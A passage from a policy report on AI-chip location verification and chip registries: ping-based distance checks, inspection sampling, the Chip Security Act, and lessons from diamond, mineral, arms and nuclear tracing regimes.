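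A valid signature proves only that the device that answered holds the secret key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. A smuggler could then leave a cheap device in Malaysia to answer for a chip that is running in China. They propose identifying chips by a hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small-scale tests, and a registry would have to tell millions apart. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips, would instead make the key harder to extract.

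A manufacturer could also put the same key into two chips and register only one of them. This is a minor concern for American export controls, since Nvidia would be risking its whole business for a few extra sales. It is more serious for an agreement to limit AI, because a government intending to cheat could order its own chip makers to do this.

### From reply time to distance

Ping-based location verification uses the time a chip takes to reply. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the random number and measures the time until the signed answer arrives.

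Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If a chip's reply arrives one millisecond after the query was sent, the signal travelled at most 200 km in total, so the chip is at most 100 km away. A smuggler might have a faster connection, such as a radio link, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second. At that speed the limit is 150 km, which a cautious inspector would use instead.

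| Round trip | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance at light speed in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |

Suppose chip 7302 should be in Malaysia and there is a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur. Mainland China is roughly 2,000 km away at its nearest point, so if the chip answers the server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be there. An answer after 30 milliseconds is inconclusive, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Kuala Lumpur behind a slow network.

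Routers, indirect cables and the chip's own processing all delay its reply, and a smuggler can lengthen that delay but not shorten it. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server that contacted it, while a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want landmark servers in or near the main data-centre hubs. Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer.

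Several landmark servers can narrow the area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how software can combine the estimated distances to find the chip's most likely position. Someone can shift that estimate by delaying the answers to some servers, but the maximum distances remain valid.

Location tests are typically precise enough only to identify the country a chip is in, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, although a landmark server very close to the chip can locate it much more precisely. Country-level precision is enough for a rule against moving chips to China. An agreement that requires chips to stay in declared buildings would need a landmark server at or near each building, or inspectors.

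Location testing is partly proven. Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which uses servers run by Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald think chip makers could add the function through a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software. Scher and Thiergart rated its feasibility as high but expected it to take two to four years. Google reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Google's task is easier because it controls the data centres, and the people running them are not expected to try to fool the test.

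### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise explained the findings in the interview with Tavenner. The study compared five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation covers satellite positioning, ping-based checks, and "topology-based" checks, which infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

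The study judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Security is difficult because evidence of a chip's location can be faked. A video can show a chip with a copied label, and a chip in Shenzhen can connect to the internet through a machine in Malaysia. Whoever holds the chip could feed a false signal to a satellite receiver, and satellite signals are also weak indoors. The result counts against CNAS's suggestion that owners might mail selected chips to a US trade office.

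The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it should detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. This is plausible, because once the servers and firmware are in place another ping costs almost nothing, whereas an inspector has to travel. The ranking holds under many different assumptions, but simulations can't replace a trial against real smugglers.

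Feldgoise also said that ping-based checks have "serious limitations." He expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks it is impossible to know how much they would deter it. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine ping-based checks with a small number of physical inspections.

One reason to keep some inspectors is that some chips will not respond to a location test. A smuggler can keep a chip offline instead of faking a response, and lawful chips go offline too. Suppose a registry lists 1 million chips, smugglers have diverted 10,000, and none of the diverted chips respond. If 2 per cent of the other 990,000 are also offline that day, 19,800 lawful chips will not respond either, and only about a third of the unresponsive chips will be diverted ones. Repeating the test a few weeks later would clear chips that were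 away for repair, but an inspector would still have to visit a bank or defence ministry that keeps its data centre disconnected for security.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. The earlier calculation for CNAS's random checks assumed that 1 per cent of chips were diverted, but it works for a shortfall of any size. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, the probability that *n* random checks detect at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

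| Share missing | Random checks | Chance of finding at least one gap |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 10 | 99% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

The 37 per cent in the first row is the difference between Megaspeed's reported imports and Nvidia's count. Ten random checks would almost certainly have exposed a shortfall of that size. For smaller shortfalls, inspectors need roughly 3 ÷ *f* checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, where *f* is the fraction missing. The total number of chips hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a registry of 10 million as for one of 100,000. But 300 checks would probably miss a shortfall of 0.1 per cent, which in a registry of 1 million is 1,000 chips, enough for more than 60 clusters at the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s.

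The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from the record of what the owner received. An inspector who instead picked chips off the racks in Megaspeed's data centres could not have detected missing ones, because every chip picked would have been present.

The chips must also be chosen individually at random, which makes checking them in person expensive. Suppose 1 million chips are spread evenly over 1,000 data centres, and ten of them have sold all their chips. Three hundred chips chosen individually would be at about 260 different sites and would give the 95 per cent chance in the table of finding a missing chip. If inspectors saved on travel by checking 100 chips at each of three sites, that chance would drop to about 3 per cent. Remote checks avoid this problem because a computer can ping chips at 260 sites in one afternoon.

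Inspectors also need access to whichever chip they choose. An owner who can refuse could hide the fact that chips are missing. Refusal is a practical concern, since Jensen Huang testified that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of its chips. A registry could treat any chip an owner refuses to show as unaccounted for and suspend further sales, as Switzerland and Germany can when a buyer refuses inspection of delivered arms.

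Inspectors must be able to verify each chip's identity using its cryptographic key. Otherwise, an operator could show an inspector chip 7302 in the morning and the same chip, relabeled 7303, that afternoon.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the formula gives only the chance of finding a gap, which may have causes other than smuggling. At the 5 per cent annual failure rate that CNAS estimated, 300 checks would find about 15 gaps without any smuggling if owners had not reported a year's breakdowns. The checks would therefore be much more informative if owners reported failures promptly.

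### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have tried since 2025 to make some form of location check compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight members of the House introduced their own version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House sponsors include Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican who later asked President Trump to end the conflict-minerals rule. Besides the location checks, exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

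The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the law's enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. Covering re-exports and transfers abroad matters because most American-designed AI chips are made outside the United States.

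The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The options include ping-based location and "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and Rehman, who has no legal background, reads the text as requiring only one of them. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when auditors are coming can prepare for them. The sampling formula supports this objection, since it fails when the owner can predict the check. But the word "periodic" does not prevent the Commerce Department from making the visits random, so regulations could fix this problem.

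The choice of mechanism could matter more than the law. If the department accepted an owner's inventory software, a company could comply using a method that failed CSET's security test. CSET recommends letting companies choose their method at first, but only from those that meet all four criteria.

As of 5 December 2026 the bill was not law. Congressional leaders planned to pass it as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Supporters had been trying since July to add three measures on chips and chip-making equipment to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026),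 in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The Trump administration sounded unenthusiastic. In November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). But on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Tim Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval congressional leaders needed. The leaders had not yet released the final text, and the defence bill still needed final votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

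According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text keeps that "or", the department will still have to decide how strong the checks are.

### Whether chip makers can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026)).

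Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in presenting it as practical. He also acknowledged that Nvidia had put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). But Nvidia's actions support his account. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country they are in. Nvidia now requires specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use this software, and Faisal reports that it can track chips for US government audits.

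The association's word "untested" is a fairer description of location verification than "infeasible". Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the underlying methods as relatively mature, but no one has yet shown that they work on hundreds of thousands of AI chips whose holders could each earn $20,000 or more by defeating the test. Nvidia has declined to say whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. The behavior of customers who install monitoring software voluntarily is poor evidence of how smugglers would behave.

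### Security and trust

Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware" in its chips. The worry is that any function that answers an outside server gives hackers or governments another way in. In reply, *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of the bill of the same name, quotes a clause saying the Act must not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The fund says this clause forbids such mechanisms, but the quoted words only keep the Act from requiring a kill switch and do not stop a manufacturer from adding one.

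The clause also limits what the Act can achieve. A chip that stops responding to location checks would be listed as suspect but keep working at full speed in its new data centre. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* discusses the future possibility that regulators could remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places. That would deter smugglers far more, but it is also what worries foreign buyers.

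Chinese regulators have already used the American proposals against Nvidia. In mid-2025, before the tracking bill had moved through Congress, they summoned the company over possible backdoors in its H20 chip, and their statement referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking, according to Fortune (2025). John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, told Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American supremacy in AI. CSIS warns that built-in tracking may push buyers towards chip makers outside the United States. How many would switch depends on whether those makers can supply comparable chips in quantity.

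Part of this problem may have a technical solution. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a chip could measure its distance from a landmark server and then report only that it is "in an allowable area". A buyer in Brazil might accept that more readily than regular reports to Washington, but the buyer would still have to trust the chip's designer, whose hardware would produce the result.

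Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and would reveal little anyway. The bill calls for something less demanding than real-time tracking, which is verifying whether chips have been diverted. The objection that tracking would reveal little is harder to answer, because a chip's reply time cannot show who is renting it.

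An international registry would also have to settle who runs the landmark servers. China would be unlikely to accept results from servers that Nvidia or the US government controls, and the United States would likewise object to Chinese ones. Each side could run its own servers near the other's declared data centres and ping the same chips, since the test needs only the list of public keys and a nearby machine that the tester trusts. The host government would still control the cables and electricity, so it could delay or block the chips' replies, but it could not make a distant chip appear close without that chip's secret key.

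## Which features made tracing work, and whether a chip registry would have them

Goods have escaped tracing regimes in six main ways, and AI chips have leaked through some version of each:

| Leak | Diamonds | Minerals | Guns and other arms | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False papers | Genuine certificates for smuggled stones | Spare mine tags on smuggled ore | End-user certificates naming the wrong army | Orders that Company-1 allegedly placed as if for its own use |
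| Third-country laundering | Central African stones sold as Congolese | Congolese coltan exported as Rwandan | Liberia's weapons bought in Nigeria's name | Servers sent through Malaysia as "computer components" |
| Lost resale records | Parcels mixed in trading hubs | Ore from several mines combined | Private sales | Sales after the server maker's first customer |
| Weak transit states | Cameroon | Rwanda's border posts | Ports without transit laws | Malaysia before its 2025 permit rule |
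| Captured auditors | Governments that review one another | A tagging scheme that exporters fund | Trade officials who also promote gun exports | Nvidia's checks on its own customers |
| Goods that change form | Cutting | Smelting | Swapped gun parts | Renting out computing power |

A captured auditor is one with a reason to please the company or government under inspection.

Nobody has measured how much escaped tracing by each route. False papers probably did the most harm, because they made later checks useless, as with the tags on smuggled coltan and Zaire's certificate for Rwanda's rifles. People who caught a leak mostly did so by comparing the record with something the cheat could not alter, such as a country's diamond output or a rocket found in Mosul. Seven features of a tracing regime either make such a comparison possible or attach a consequence to it.

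### Identity in the object and control over tags

American gun tracing is the best argument for building a permanent identity into the object itself, because ATF can follow one stamped number through many companies' separate records. ITSCI puts its numbers on bags, so a number remains valid even if a trader changes the ore inside. But a permanent identity does not prevent diversion. The Bulgarian anti-tank missile found in Ramadi was diverted even though it had a traceable number and accurate delivery papers.

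A chip registry would have a better identifier than guns have, because modern AI chips can sign messages with a secret key. Ansari expects government laboratories to be able to open a chip and probe its circuits, but thinks it implausible that they would do this to thousands of chips one by one. A government that tampered with the design or the factory could compromise a whole production run. A signature is therefore strong evidence of a chip's identity when the concern is smuggling, but weaker evidence when a state makes its own chips.

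The best evidence for controlling who issues tags comes from Rwanda, where traders said that smugglers and buyers could obtain ITSCI's tags. But controls that are too slow can encourage smuggling, as in the Central African Republic, where waits of up to three months for approval gave honest dealers a motive to smuggle. The draft treaty's requirement of 14 days' notice for each transfer could give chip resellers a similar motive.

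AI chips have few possible issuers. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen facilities that could make advanced-generation chips in 2023. Deciding who may hold an account in the registry is harder. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of being created and later became its largest customer in Southeast Asia. Sellers earn money by approving buyers, so someone else should vet the buyers.

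### Quantities and resales

Quantity reconciliation, which checks whether recorded amounts match, worked best against the Republic of the Congo, which exported more diamonds than it could have mined. It failed in Cameroon, where most smuggled stones were never recorded. Chips are closer to the Congolese case, because a registry could start from the manufacturer's own sales records. They are also easier to reconcile than ore and rough diamonds, which lose weight in processing.

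Nvidia's count at Megaspeed showed that 50,000 chips were missing from the company's sites, but it didn't identify which ones. Free Malaysia Today reports that two Chinese companies installed Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. Epoch AI believes that most of the missing chips are also Blackwells. With serial numbers from both places, investigators could find out whether any of the Shanghai chips came from Megaspeed.

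California is the best example of tracking resales. Private sales, gifts and loans of guns there must go through a licensed dealer, who sends the details to the state. California also requires police to submit every gun used or suspected in a crime for tracing, so its traced guns are a less selective sample of crime guns than those elsewhere. *Predicting Short Time-to-Crime Guns* could therefore use records of 7.8 million sales and transfers from 2010 to 2020 and trace records for 380,619 recovered guns. However, California's database includes rifles and shotguns only from 2014 onward, and a chip registry would similarly start without records of chips sold before it opened.

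California's experience doesn't prove that recording resales reduces diversion. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* also found that guns travel between states in "complicated webs", so strict rules in one state may not sufficiently affect the supply of guns there. Most proposed chip registries would cover resales, but a purely American registry would depend on foreign resellers to report the sales they make to each other. The records would be useful even if some resellers lied. Older studies cited in *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* found that dealers who had supplied crime guns in the past were more likely to supply more. Inspectors could likewise use chip resellers' histories to decide whom to visit first.

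### Independent checks, published data and penalties

Conflict Armament Research is the best argument for using inspectors whom the traced party does not pay. It uncovered re-exports that the US Army had not reported to its suppliers. But independence was not enough in the Supermicro case, where prosecutors say the defendants deceived US government inspectors.

The purpose of a visit also matters. Epoch AI cites a report about a broker called William, who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order's size triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted. An installation check protects the customer's purchase, but a registry inspector would need to ask whether the customer was allowed to have the chips.

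Official inspections also have limited coverage. ATF audits only an estimated 12 to 40 per cent of gun dealers in any five-year period, according to *Firearm availability and police shootings of citizens*. A chip registry could check far more holders with remote tests, if someone other than the chips' designer ran the landmark servers.

The evidence for publishing data is mixed. Global Witness could expose ITSCI's failures partly because ITSCI published its members' names and its incidents. Security Today's *Study* (2012) describes research in Milwaukee which found that far more guns reached criminals soon after retail sale once Congress had restricted ATF's release of trace data. The same measures gave gun sellers other protections, so the secrecy may explain only part of the increase. Better Mining's secrecy did not stop it from gaining exporters that ITSCI had suspended, which is evidence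 against relying on voluntary publication.

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee public data. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) found that 61 per cent of the Arms Trade Treaty members due to report their 2025 trade had done so by late August. Members have also kept private 23 of their 94 initial reports on how they apply the treaty. Of the main chip registry proposals, only *OHGOOD* would publish who owns the chips by default. Other registries could at least publish each country's totals, so that outsiders could compare them with customs figures without learning what each company had bought.

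A penalty works when its target has something to lose and no other way to trade. Ghana accepted outside supervision to protect its legal diamond trade. But buyers could still get the Central African Republic's embargoed stones through its neighbours, and exporters suspended by ITSCI could join another scheme. ATF can revoke a negligent gun dealer's licence but usually doesn't.

IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer* also objects to yes-or-no verdicts on whole countries because they leave little room for gradual improvement. A chip registry could act against a single reseller or data centre instead. But Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia banned it. For such a penalty to work, server makers and distributors would have to honour the same suspension list, and a government would have to punish those that didn't.

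### Cutting, smelting and renting

A tracing regime ties its records to a particular form of the goods, so a cheat can escape it by changing that form. The Kimberley Process covers rough diamonds, so its certificate is no longer useful once a workshop cuts the stone. Smelting also removes the physical evidence of origin, so an inspector cannot tell which mines supplied a batch of refined tantalum and has to trust the smelter's purchase records.

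When an owner rents out a chip's computing power, the chip's key still works, it still responds to the landmark server on time, and its serial number is still in the right rack. The forbidden customer takes away only the result, such as the models that Chinese engineers reportedly planned to carry home from Malaysia. Tech Policy Press points out that a chip in Singapore could be running regional services for an American company or be part of a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China.

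A change of owner can also go undetected. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that at least two Nvidia customers in California have Chinese owners. If their chips stay in the United States, customs officers will not see them and a location test will show nothing wrong.

Governments can extend control over a product after it changes form. The G7 did this by banning Russian diamonds even if they had been cut in other countries. The US rule on rented computing power is similar, according to Morrison Foerster. It covers a data centre that starts serving a forbidden customer long after the export, even if its present owner took no part in the original sale. It also applies to American chips inside a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value. Both measures still depend heavily on what companies declare or know, since officials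 cannot tell a polished stone's origin or a chip's user by looking at it.

Quantity reconciliation could provide a check on rentals. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre accounts for its chips' working hours and inspectors ask whether enough hours remain for a forbidden training run. In an invented month of 30 days, a site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours:

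| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 7,200,000 |
| Billed to identified customers | 6,100,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 700,000 |
| Unexplained | 400,000 |

The unexplained hours are less than 6 per cent of the total. Even at half speed, the chips could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, more than the draft treaty would allow for any training run.

Cloud companies already keep most of the necessary records for billing, and Ansari considers this kind of monitoring ready to use. But the companies write these records themselves, and an "identified customer" could be a front company. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, although they call such a centre "a tall order". A registry of owners and locations would therefore do less to stop leaks through renting than leaks of other kinds.

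### An example with 10,000 chips

Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 AI chips, in 1,250 servers, through a reseller in a third country. The buyer, a data-centre company in the same country, is secretly working with the reseller. The company installs 9,400 chips, and the reseller sends the other 600 to a forbidden country in crates marked as computer parts.

| | Paper certificates | Numbered tags | Device identity with random checks |
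|---|---|---|---|
| Record after delivery | 10,000 chips received | 10,000 serial numbers at the site | 10,000 public keys at the site |
| Result of a check | Documents agree | 600 numbers missing, unless the company has copied them onto other chips | About 8 of 100 chips fail to answer, instead of 2 |
| If a diverted chip turns up abroad | The certificate has no number to match | The number leads to the buyer, unless someone has removed it | The key leads to the buyer |

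With paper certificates, the buyer signs for 10,000 chips and later confirms that they arrived. Customs officers could catch the 600 diverted chips only by opening the right crates. Mirror statistics, which compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports, would hardly help. At $31,000 each, the 600 chips are worth $18.6 million, less than 1 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian figures.

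Numbered tags let an inspector check for specific chips. The company could respond by engraving the 600 missing numbers on cheaper chips, or by reporting the diverted chips as broken. At CNAS's failure rate of 5 per cent, about 500 of the 10,000 chips would break down in a year, so 600 reported failures might not seem suspicious. The draft treaty would prevent such false reports by requiring inspectors to witness the destruction of chips.

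With device identity, the inspector's computer picks 100 chips at random from the registry and sends each a message. About six of them will be diverted chips that the smugglers keep offline, and the chance that the sample contains at least one diverted chip is 1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰, or 99.8 per cent. If 2 per cent of the lawful chips are also offline, about eight chips in total will fail to reply. An honest site would have eight or more chips offline in only about one in 1,000 such tests.

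If the reseller had diverted only 20 chips, a sample of 100 would have just an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The inspector could instead message all 10,000 chips with little extra effort, but about 220 would not respond, 200 of them for innocent reasons.

All three systems would miss a company that kept the 600 chips in its racks and rented them to a forbidden customer. If the chips were H100s, they would also fall below the US rental rule's threshold, which is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

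### Where AI chips are easier and harder to trace

Chips are valuable enough to make tracing each one affordable. A 50-kilogram bag of Rwandan coltan is worth about $2,200 at 2024 prices, so a $31,000 chip is worth as much as 14 bags. If CNAS's proposed programme of $11 million a year covered a million chips, it would cost the government $11 a chip. But their high value also attracts smugglers.

Unlike diamonds, minerals and firearms, a chip can respond to a test of its location. IAPS considers location tests more effective when combined with a central registry. The two complement each other because the test shows whether a chip is roughly where its owner says it is, and inspectors can use the registry to see which chips should have responded.

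State buyers are a serious difficulty. The US Army's re-exports show that a powerful government can break its promises to suppliers and keep buying. An exemption for military data centres could also leave some of the largest clusters uncounted.

Resale is lawful in China, the main destination for smuggled chips, so a holder there has no reason to help an inspector. Legal exports may now also make smuggling harder to detect. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses the American decision to sell China H200s, which are more recent than H100s. Once some H200s are in China lawfully, finding one there no longer proves diversion. Laundering had little purpose when all such chips were forbidden, but a dealer could now pass off a smuggled H200 as a licensed one. Inspectors could tell the two apart by serial number if the exporter had registered every licensed chip. Tang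 and Tran also find that the sales do not appear to have slowed China's effort to develop its own AI hardware, which an American registry would not cover.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that the grey market in chips is growing faster than the regulatory apparatus meant to contain it. Rapid growth also weakens reconciliation. If a company's deliveries double every seven months, as the capacity of the largest data centre has recently done, and each chip takes a month to install, about 9 per cent of the chips delivered so far will be in crates or in transit at any time. A dishonest company could hide a few per cent more among them, and an inspector would have to see the crates to find out. Diamond and coltan officials have rarely had to count a stock that grows this fast.

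### Nuclear safeguards as the model

Some researchers think nuclear safeguards are a better model for a chip registry than any trade scheme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its inspectors allow for the possibility that a government is cheating. By contrast, the Kimberley Process and ITSCI leave much of the checking to governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* starts from the nuclear comparison, and Ansari calls the parallels "genuine". Enriched uranium and AI chips are both expensive and countable, and both come from a concentrated supply chain.

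The nuclear system also tracks material between facilities, using an accounting method much like a chip registry. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals. The cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose for data centres would serve a similar purpose.

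Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical signals that chip inspectors would lack. A border guard with the right equipment can detect nuclear material because it is radioactive, whereas a crate of AI chips gives off nothing unusual. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) identifies a deeper problem, which is that permitted and forbidden computing in a data centre leave no physical traces that distinguish them. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring how far a plant has enriched its uranium. The nuclear model therefore offers little help with rented computing power, although it would help to show that the chips were still there.

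There are also many more chips to watch. If inspectors put one seal on each server of eight chips, 23,000 seals would cover 184,000 chips, or roughly 1 per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold through 2025. Sealing whole rooms would cover many more chips per seal at a site with 100,000 chips, but would help little with thousands of small sites.

Nuclear safeguards took decades to build and still depend on governments' consent. Ansari does not think AI inspectors could wait for perfect hardware, and recommends the nuclear standard of tamper evidence, under which a government that tampers with its own chips should leave signs that inspectors can find later. That standard suits an agreement between states with large declared data centres. Nuclear safeguards offer fewer lessons about resellers who change their names, brokers who place false orders, or ports that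 earn money from fast transit, which are the problems that currently let chips reach China. A registry for export controls should draw mainly on lessons from arms and mineral tracing, while a treaty registry would also need nuclear-style inspections.

### Limits of the evidence

The evidence for each of the seven features comes from a handful of examples. Several of these examples are not independent, because the same campaign groups and UN experts investigated much of the trade in diamonds and coltan. The features were also introduced together. The Kimberley Process, for instance, introduced several of them just after wars had ended, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

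Researchers have come closest to controlled tests with American guns. *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices* (Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli, 2006) examines a shop that had sold more than half of the guns that Milwaukee police recovered from criminals soon after retail sale. The shop stopped selling small, cheap handguns in May 1999, so the researchers could compare the periods before and after the change with each other and with trends elsewhere. *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006) compares three cities where police had run stings with cities where they had not. Both studies needed a steady supply of recovered guns, and investigators have found too few diverted chips to attempt anything similar.

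All the cases also concern leaks that somebody detected. Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise compares chip smuggling to an iceberg, and undetected smuggling may work differently. A smuggler who moves 20 chips at a time leaves fewer invoices than Company-1 did, so large companies probably play a smaller role than the known cases suggest.

A company can look bad just because it sells a lot. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* found that 10 per cent of dealers had sold 95 per cent of the state's recovered crime guns, but the concentration was much weaker after adjusting for how many guns each dealer sold. Supermicro and Megaspeed dominate Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, but both handled very large numbers of chips. Without figures for each reseller's lawful sales, nobody can tell whether these two diverted an unusually large share of their chips or just handled more chips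 than other resellers.
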